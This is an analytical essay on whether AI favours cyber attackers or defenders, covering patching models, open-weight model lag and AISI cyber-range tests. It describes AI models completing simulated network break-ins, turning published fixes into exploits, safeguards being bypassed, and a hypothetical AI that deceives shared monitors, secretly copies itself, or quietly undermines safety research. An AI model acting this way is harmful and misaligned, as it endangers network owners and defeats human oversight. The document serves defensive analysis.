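*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attack and defence as a process over time. In its main case, the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. A company that doubles its patching speed but finds flaws no faster will soon have nothing left to patch, while attackers keep finding flaws it doesn't know about.

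Garfinkel and Dafoe also ignore the order of events. Their formula counts a flaw that both sides find as safe, even if the attacker found it a month earlier. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) instead models a race for each flaw. If the attacker finds it at an average rate $\lambda$ and the defender finds and neutralises it at rate $m$, the attacker wins with probability $\lambda/(\lambda + m)$. If the attacker needs 100 days on average and the defender needs 50, the attacker wins a third of the races. That share stays the same if AI makes both ten times as fast. In this model, equal progress gives the defender no late advantage, although faster repair can still shorten a break-in.

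Attackers also respond to what defenders do. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's investment in AI raises the attacker's return on AI, because the attacker has more defence to defeat. Few criminals would learn to evade a malware detector that five firms use, but many would if every bank used it. Investment in defence can still be worthwhile, but a forecast that holds attackers' effort constant will overstate its benefit.

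### Finding flaws and installing patches

Attackers gain most in these models when flaws are plentiful and repair is slow. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses data on real software to model the number of flaws and the speed of repair.

They describe the search for flaws with a power law, in which the rate of discovery at time $t$ is $kt^{-\alpha}$. The coefficient $k$ sets the initial rate, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. For basic fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, they use an exponent of 3. A fuzzer that follows this rule from day 1 has found 99% of the flaws it will ever find by day 10. Running it faster only lets the software maker fix the same flaws sooner, perhaps before release.

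For groups of people, the exponent is only about 0.4. The total number of flaws found has no mathematical limit when the exponent is below 1. At 0.4, each tenfold increase in testing multiplies that total by about four. Lohn and Jackson therefore welcome tools that search faster but worry about tools that search more creatively, because the more creative tools could keep finding flaws in software that people already use.

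This seriously challenges the hope that defenders will eventually find every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives defenders a late advantage because it assumes a fixed number of flaws. If capable AI searches more like people than like a fuzzer, each new model may find a new set of flaws that defenders will have to fix under time pressure. Every real program has a finite number of flaws, but that does little to help the people who run it today if finding them all takes twenty years.

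Lohn and Jackson's model of patching points to installation as the bottleneck. About 80% of flaws already had a patch when they became public, but after 100 days only about half of all machines had the patches for half of all flaws. Eliminating the time it takes to write patches would reduce the peak share of exposed machines by about 13%. Making installation five times as fast would reduce the peak by about 25%, and would help far more by day 100. (They give that later reduction as "400 percent", which is impossible as written. They may mean that exposure would otherwise be five times as high.)

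The model's most worrying result is that equal progress in attack and defence would leave more systems exposed. If AI wrote both attacks and patches instantly, about 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those tools, because people would still take just as long to install the patches. The model uses data from before 2022 and assumes that attackers spread a working attack without delay, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the increase itself is hard to doubt while installation remains slow. Automatic updates would help, as would better ways to test that a patch won't break anything.

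Patching does not protect against an employee clicking a bad link, but their model is more favourable to defenders in this case. With ordinary phishing emails, an attacker's best plan is to send 26 to an organisation, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. AI that writes as convincingly as a careful human raises that chance to 84% with nine emails. An automated detector that catches a quarter of the emails brings it back to 28%. Firms that criminals already target may therefore notice little change, while small firms that were never worth the effort of a personal email may start receiving such emails.

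### Access, cost and tolerance for mistakes

Real attackers and defenders seldom have equal tools or equal budgets, although assuming both makes the mathematics easier. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that affect whether AI mainly protects or harms society: its raw capability, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the social and political setting. The list is useful mainly because it treats access as a variable, but it gives the factors no weights, so it cannot predict who wins.

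Who has access to an AI system can matter more than how capable it is. In the 100-flaw example, suppose defenders have a system that finds half the flaws and attackers have one that finds a tenth. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers are left with five. If the two sides swap systems, attackers are left with 45. Early access can be very valuable to defenders who use it to make repairs. Corsi and colleagues add that restricting access can keep AI from people who would use it for protection, so a small hospital outside the early-access group may gain nothing until criminals have a similar model.

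*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, September 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds the cost of running AI. Older automated security tools were cheap enough to run everywhere. If the best AI needs a lot of computing power to search for flaws, a defender may not be able to afford to run it on every system. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs and a thorough search of each costs $2,000. Searching them all costs $2 million, but a criminal who needs only one way in can search ten for $20,000. The problem is smaller for widely used software, because its maker can pay for one search on behalf of every customer.

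Withers also considers how much of an attack AI can carry out by itself. He notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. An AI that handled every stage would remove much of that delay. In 2025 he called AI's ability to carry out attacks by itself nascent, but the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face ten months later suggests that this ability soon advanced.

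His other variable is how much failure each side can tolerate. A criminal whose AI crashes the target's computers can try another target, but a hospital whose defensive AI shuts down the wrong computers suffers the kind of disruption an attack would cause. Lohn and Jackson similarly describe administrators who delay patches because a faulty one can be as bad as an attack.

### The weakest-link argument

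Defenders of a society also have to protect more than software. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) ask whether obedient AI could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. They argue that if attackers can win in one domain, and that victory is enough for a takeover, defences in the other domains cannot prevent it. For example, excellent cyber security would not help against an engineered pathogen that killed nearly everyone.

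Barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem", but it is close to a tautology because it assumes that victory in one domain is enough. The argument depends on whether such a domain exists, and they admit that they do not know how strong an AI would have to be in one domain to win. An AI that hacked every power station, for example, might still need people to repair them.

Layered defence makes the weakest-link argument easier to test. Suppose a route to catastrophe has three independent safeguards that each stop 80% of attempts, so that only 0.8% of attempts get past all three. Now suppose there are two routes like this and a third with only one such safeguard. An attacker who tries each route once has about a 21% chance of success. Making the first two routes perfectly safe reduces this only to 20%, while adding a second safeguard to the third reduces it to under 6%. The weakest-link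 argument therefore helps defenders decide where to spend money, but it does not show that defence is hopeless.

The calculation overstates the defender's chances in two ways. It assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an AI that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive three monitors built on the same model. It also assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt. If the attacker makes 100 attempts and the defender learns nothing from them, a 0.8% chance of success per attempt becomes about 55% overall. Barten and Martin tell a story in which an AI passes its safety tests and secretly copies itself, but monitoring of network traffic and computing use exposes it in time. In the story, one layer compensates for the failure of another, but this depends on the AI leaving clues and moving slowly enough for people to act on them. In a comment under the post, Seth Herd suggests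 that such defences would work against roughly human-level AI for months or years, but not against an AI that could out-think its opponents.

Barten and Martin add that defensive AI must obey the law, while hostile AI can ignore it. A hostile AI can hide on any computer it can hack, while a security company has few powers outside its clients' systems. Police can act more widely, but only after someone breaks a law and only within their territory, and an army that acted abroad might start a war. Operating legally also gives defenders advantages, such as money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

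The law probably matters less for preventing attacks than for pursuing attackers. A hospital can patch its own computers without anyone's permission, but a security firm that finds 10,000 vulnerable computers belonging to strangers generally cannot legally repair them, while a criminal can ignore the law and break in. Governments could give defenders wider powers, though Barten and Martin warn that these could threaten citizens.

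### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should build the missing defences much faster. His programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving any one authority control over everyone else. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he presents it as an alternative to slowing or pausing AI. He sorts defences into four groups: large physical ones such as fortifications and satellite internet, biological ones such as vaccines, cyber security, and protection against deception.

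Buterin also responds to the weakest-link argument by arguing that strong defences in some domains can compensate for weak ones in others. For example, he says cannons made castles far less useful but did not clearly make warfare as a whole easier for attackers. His argument is persuasive when an attacker must eventually pass through a well-defended domain, as when a hacker needs to move stolen money through a bank. It is less persuasive for a contagious disease, which can spread without passing through such a domain.

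In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied his view to the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and humanity reaches either utopia or extinction by 2030. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences hardly improve. A world that could cure most diseases, he argued, could also detect and block new ones much better than we can today, and its people could use their own AI to find software flaws and resist manipulation. He concluded that a takeover through biology, hacking or persuasion was far from certain.

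He is right that a forecaster who expects AI to speed up the research behind a weapon should not assume that research on protection stands still. But people still have to install what researchers invent, and putting new ventilation in every school would take even longer than updating software. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, by the blogger Shanzson, reports that Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, agreed that more defensive technology could appear if AI took longer to develop. If that second-hand account is right, much of their disagreement is about how much time defenders will have.

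### Has the balance ever really shifted?

Some sceptics of these models think that new technology rarely upsets the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a wave of biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend. The sceptics therefore argue that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance should explain why it differs from gunpowder, aircraft and computers.

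The record of losses is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but it doesn't measure how strong defence is relative to attack, because people expose less when they cannot protect what they expose. If encryption had stayed weak, few people would bank online, and losses from online theft might be as modest as they are now. Encryption also shows that the balance can shift greatly towards defence. During the Second World War, governments could break their enemies' codes with enough effort, while today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly.

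War deaths are an especially poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the First World War, in which machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders but the death toll was immense. A long-run average can also stay flat despite terrible decades. Offensive-then-defensive scaling predicts such a temporary period of danger. Societies had generations to adapt to gunpowder but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

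### Is the balance too vague to guide policy?

A more damaging objection is that there may be no single balance between attack and defence to shift. The blog The Course Correct raises this objection to what it calls "naive defensive acceleration". The balance depends on who is attacking whom and why, so a defence that helps in one conflict can do harm in another.

The essay's best example is a country that builds walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive project makes a biological attack more likely. The essay argues for more attention to alliances and institutions that can deal with threats before they mature, though it does not reject defensive technology altogether.

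Political scientists have argued for decades about the balance between offence and defence, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asks whether any meaningful balance affects how likely or severe wars are. In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* answered the charge of vagueness by defining the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe make this definition more precise by letting the ratio change with the defender's investment and the degree of success the attacker wants. Policymakers can then try to estimate the ratio for a particular kind of attack, though not for "AI" as a whole.

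Even a well-defined shift towards defence may not make states better off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because they spend heavily on deterrence in that case. A modest shift towards defence from a strong offensive advantage could therefore leave them worse off, even though war would become less likely.

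These objections have much less force for everyday defence against criminals. A hospital that installs security patches does not make others easier to attack, though it may divert criminals to another hospital, and it can tell that the patches are worth installing without a theory of war. The objections matter more for defences that would protect an aggressor from the consequences of its own attack, such as a missile shield or a vaccine that only one state possesses. A vaccine available to every country carries much less of this risk.

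## When slower growth helps the defender

Slower growth in AI capability gives defenders more time, but how much that helps depends on how fast they work. It may make little difference to a security team that can protect its systems within a week whether AI capability doubles every four months or every twelve, while a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years could be vulnerable at either rate.

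### How far AI moves before a defence is ready

Suppose AI capability doubles every $D$ months. A bank looks at what AI can do today and starts building protection against it, which takes $L$ months. By the time the protection works, capability has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{C(t+L)}{C(t)} = \frac{C_0 \cdot 2^{(t+L)/D}}{C_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}} = 2^{L/D}$$

| Defence lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
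|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | about 11 times | 4 times |

Only the ratio $L/D$ matters, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the speed of growth. With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, the bank's defence faces AI eight times as capable as the AI it was built for. If the bank cuts its lag to six months, or if AI capability takes eight months to double, the factor falls to 2.8. The bank can do little about the pace of AI, but it may be able to shorten its own lag.

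The formula assumes smooth growth, a lag that AI doesn't affect, and a single measure of capability. A jump in capability just before the defence goes live would leave the bank worse off than the table suggests. The average pace is also uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's time horizon on cyber tasks doubled every 8 months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February. For a defence that takes a year, the revision raises the factor from 2.8 to 5.9. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend.

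If capability means time horizon, a factor of eight means that AI can complete tasks eight times as long, which does not mean it will do eight times as much damage. The factor matters most for defences that a more capable attacker can evade. For example, a filter that recognises today's scam emails may fail against a slightly better writer, while a repaired software flaw stays repaired however capable the attacker becomes.

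Slower growth also lets defenders put more people on each threat, a benefit the formula leaves out. If a new threat appears every three months and each takes a year to defend against, defenders have four projects running at once. If threats appear half as often, they have two, and can put twice as many people on each.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can start preparing for a new capability before criminals have it. A few rich companies usually build the most capable models, and everyone else gets something comparable later. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

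Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to control. One is the frontier, the most capable models of the day, which only a few companies with huge data centres can train. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Keeping a fixed capability away from criminals gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear weapons still require enriched uranium, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that limiting their spread still took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

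Toner would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability and use the time to prepare. Her examples include teaching operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the general idea, societal adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

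A government can give defenders more time to prepare by encouraging companies to keep new models private for longer, or by paying for tests that predict a capability before it arrives. If a model stays private for five months and a reliable forecast comes three months before that period begins, defenders have eight months.

Toner does not promise that this will be enough. She does not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. A buffer between the leading companies and criminals does not protect against those companies' own models.

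### Why the buffer ends

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities spread and why the richest developers can still stay ahead. It writes a model's performance as $p = f_c(i)$, where $i$ is the money spent on computing power for training and $f_c$ gives the performance it buys. Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise $f_c$ over time, so the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Smaller companies can eventually train models that only the richest could train before, but by then the richest have better ones.

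Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long this takes. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and algorithms for recognising images halved the computing power they needed every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result about every 6.5 months. If each halving takes $h$ months, a follower can afford the leader's model after

$$B = h \log_2 \frac{i_{\text{leader}}}{i_{\text{follower}}}$$

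months. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 22 months, and a group with a thousandth waits more than five years. Language models may not follow the trend for image recognition, so these numbers are only illustrative.

However, criminals don't have to wait until they can train a model themselves if a well-funded follower releases an open-weight one. The length of the buffer therefore depends mainly on the most capable developer willing to publish its weights, and very little on what criminals can afford.

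Pilz and colleagues see some hope in the leaders' continuing advantage, because a defender with the best model could find flaws before attackers with weaker models do. If the best model criminals can download is five months behind the leading one, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the leading model's time horizon is about twice as long. But this advantage shrinks if models approach a ceiling beyond which more computing power adds little. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects diminishing returns to let cheaply trained models approach the performance of the best ones. A better model may also be of little use where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one had helped to design.

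### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer for open-weight models is now several months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in general capability at about four months. In cyber security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

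The range comes from two kinds of test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model about four months older on 70 separate cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, the lag was about seven months. AISI gave the second result less weight because that test had fewer scenarios, and because a model that fails a long attack may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

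The gap looks much wider on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model never ran its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws. Defenders who care only about complete break-ins might have concluded in July that they had plenty of time.

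GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, soon made that look optimistic. It produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in warning people about open-weight models. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Alexander Barry for Epoch AI, reached a fairly similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. The buffer is short on any of these measures, and one new release can end it.

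### A race against the buffer

Protection arrives in time only if finding the flaws, repairing them and installing the repairs together take less time than the buffer:

$$T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{repair}} + T_{\text{install}} < B$$

Suppose the buffer lasts 150 days, and defenders take 60 days to find a set of flaws, 30 to repair them and 100 to install the patches. They finish 40 days late. AI that halves the time for finding and repairing saves 45 days, so they finish with five days to spare. If installation takes 160 days, they finish late even if AI does everything else instantly.

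Anthropic gave defenders a head start when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first let only selected defenders use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after the announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was withholding the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, which lengthened the head start by about a tenth. The extra time probably helped defenders more than the controls did, since simple techniques got around the controls 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests.

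Finding 10,000 flaws is an achievement, but it covers only the first term of the inequality. Many of those flaws may still have been unrepaired when the buffer ended.

Publishing a fix also starts a second, much shorter race between attackers who can study the fix and the update that delivers it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took under two days and cost about $1,000 in computing power, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing. Firefox ships updates weekly, so an attacker could have had a working attack days before the update arrived. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Software makers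 can avoid part of this danger by keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship, which costs far less than slowing AI down.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stands by that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), though he admits to being nervous and now expects an expensive period of turbulence. He takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working.

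He is right that nothing so far resembles the collapse some people predicted. But by the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent months searching with Mythos. A mild autumn after that head start is poor evidence of what would have happened in April without it. Two months is also a short time to judge by, because some attackers are slow and some victims take a while to notice.

### Using AI labour for defence

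A slowdown would help more if AI did much of the defensive work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls for a large effort, which he names "AI for AI safety", to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. AI systems could search for flaws in other systems, design tests for dangerous behaviour and help people enforce limits on development.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI is very useful for safety work but not yet able to disempower people. If that range is three doublings wide, AI crosses it in 12 months with a doubling time of four months, and in 36 months with a doubling time of 12 months. This suggests a slowdown helps most inside the sweet spot, because capable AI workers are available during the extra months. The same slowdown a few years earlier would mostly give people time to work without them.

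The upper end of the range also depends on defences. An AI that could seize control of poorly protected data centres might fail against well-protected ones, so good defensive work widens the range and leaves time for more such work.

The range of capability in which AI can do good safety research but is not yet dangerous may be narrow or may not exist. AI may learn to hack or deceive first, because safety research is harder to check. An AI with goals of its own might also do excellent work on everything except the research that would expose it. People would then believe they were making progress while the dangerous problems remained. Good oversight could catch some of this, but if it already existed, people would need less help from AI.

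AI workers that could help with defence protect people only if their owners assign them to it. One proposal is for developers to reserve a share of their AI labour for defence. If a company raises that share from 2% to 12%, defence gets six times as much labour and everything else loses only about a tenth. That seems worthwhile, at least until the defensive work is held up by steps that only people can do.

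The computing power a company reserves for safety work has to grow with its total. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total will be less than 7% of the total in one year and about 2% in two.

### When extra time is wasted

Even the largest plausible slowdown in AI may not give institutions enough time to put defences in place. If AI capability doubles every four months and a government takes three years to deploy a defence, capability grows 512-fold in the meantime. Halving the speed of growth reduces that to about 23-fold, which is a huge improvement but probably still far too much. In *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI speeds up research on underwater sensors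 tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, but the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on being hard to find. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

However, institutions can do much of the slow work in advance. A health ministry can agree emergency contracts with vaccine makers before it knows which virus is coming, and a regulator can approve a procedure for urgent software updates before anyone needs one. Such measures shorten $L$ at any speed of growth, though they work less well for submarines.

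A slowdown can also delay the defence itself. Suppose a defence needs $H$ months of human work, but people can't begin until AI has improved by $k$ more doublings. The lag is then $L = H + kD$, and the factor becomes

$$2^{L/D} = 2^{k + H/D}$$

If a defence needs six months of human work and must also wait for two doublings in AI capability, capability grows by a factor of about 11 before the defence is ready when the doubling time is four months, and 5.7 when it is twelve. Slower growth can never bring the factor below 4, because the defence still has to wait for both doublings. This is a serious problem for a vaccine that requires much better AI to design. It matters less for protective masks, staff training or automatic updates, which people can work on with the AI they have. Developers can also give defenders access to a new model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

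Followers may keep going while the leaders slow down. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a follower and both double their capability every four months, so the lead is 1.5 doublings. If the leader alone slows to one doubling every eight months, the follower catches up in a year and defenders lose their buffer. If both slow to that rate, the lead stays at 1.5 doublings and the buffer grows from six months to twelve. A slowdown therefore helps defenders when everyone joins it, because it reduces $L/D$ and lengthens the buffer, but it can harm them when only one company slows down.

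This calculation is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders' discoveries. Pilz and colleagues note that improvements in algorithms spread through leaks and through employees who change companies, so followers might also slow down if the leaders discovered less. But followers make their own discoveries too, so it would be unwise to count on their progress stalling. A better response is to seek a joint slowdown, or for a leader to delay only the public release of its models. Delaying release preserves the leader's advantage but does nothing to reduce the risk from models inside the company.

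A company that gains six months may use them to develop products, because customers pay for products and a rival may be doing the same. Reserving AI labour for defence is meant to prevent this, but a company that reserves 12% while its rivals reserve 2% is at a disadvantage. A shared commitment would remove much of that disadvantage if outsiders could check that companies kept to it. Some defence also pays for itself, since banks and software makers will buy tools that find flaws in their systems, but nobody has a comparable commercial reason to pay for a warning system against new diseases.

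People may also do nothing because no warning persuades them. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials have less of an information gap than a "visceral belief gap". Alarming predictions can make this worse when they fail. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. An official who remembers that and sees only a turbulent autumn may ignore the next warning, even if it is better founded.

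Governments and companies can rely less on persuasion if they decide beforehand which test results will trigger which actions. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, although most such measures remained voluntary. A company that has promised to restrict a model once it passes a certain hacking test can act without waiting for a disaster. The company may still change its promise after seeing the result, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company enforce it.

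### Does slow adoption already provide the time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defenders already have much of the time they need. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is the standard comparison. Factories at first used it only to replace a central source of mechanical power, as Pruet and colleagues mention. They had to reorganise production before they got most of the benefit.

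On this view, $D$ in the formula should reflect how fast AI gains real influence, not the doubling time of a benchmark. If gaining that influence takes decades, a lag of one or two years is manageable. The argument is strong for harms that come from adoption. An AI that makes bad diagnoses can't harm a hospital's patients until the hospital uses it, and a hospital that adopts it slowly has time to find the errors.

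It is much weaker for deliberate attacks. Criminals can adopt AI tools without a procurement committee, staff training or a regulator's approval, so slow adoption can work against the defender. If hospitals take three years to adopt AI security tools and criminals take three weeks to adopt AI hacking tools, the hospitals' slow adoption lengthens $L$ without giving them any more time.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI, and they point out that defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers do. Large software makers adopt such tools quickly, but a hospital whose equipment is hard to update is still limited by how quickly it can make changes.

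## Controlled tests of AI in cyber attack and defence

A hospital that can only change its computers slowly needs to know what AI could do to them in the meantime. Researchers test this by having AI systems attack and repair computers set up for the purpose. In April 2026, the best model completed a simulated break-in in three out of ten attempts. By December, two newer models were beating a much better protected network every time. AI also repairs software well, at least when someone tells it where the flaw is. But very few tests make attackers and defenders compete, so it is hard to judge which side is ahead.

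### How long a hacking task AI can finish

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but usually requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

AISI's February 2026 estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months seems fairly solid. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. But the test was too easy to measure the horizons of two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

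For these results, AISI allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A short hacking task tests one skill, while a real break-in can require dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for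 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Two other ranges, "Cooling Tower" and "Zero Energy", imitate an industrial control system and a company that does sensitive research.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
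| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six may be partly luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely. A small improvement could be enough to explain the rise. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

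The results for Zero Energy are harder to attribute to luck. AISI planted a route to success in its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route, built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first try. If its true success rate were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

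GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. They were also cheap to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A setup error made the task easier than AISI had intended by giving both models too much initial access to internal systems, though no login details, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public versions from helping with attacks. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum.

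The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

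### Finding flaws and repairing them

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the largest public test of automated repair. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams searched open-source software for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA first reported these as 77% and 61% of the planted flaws, and later corrected the shares to 86% and 68%. The counts did not change, so the correction implies that there were 63 planted flaws, not 70.

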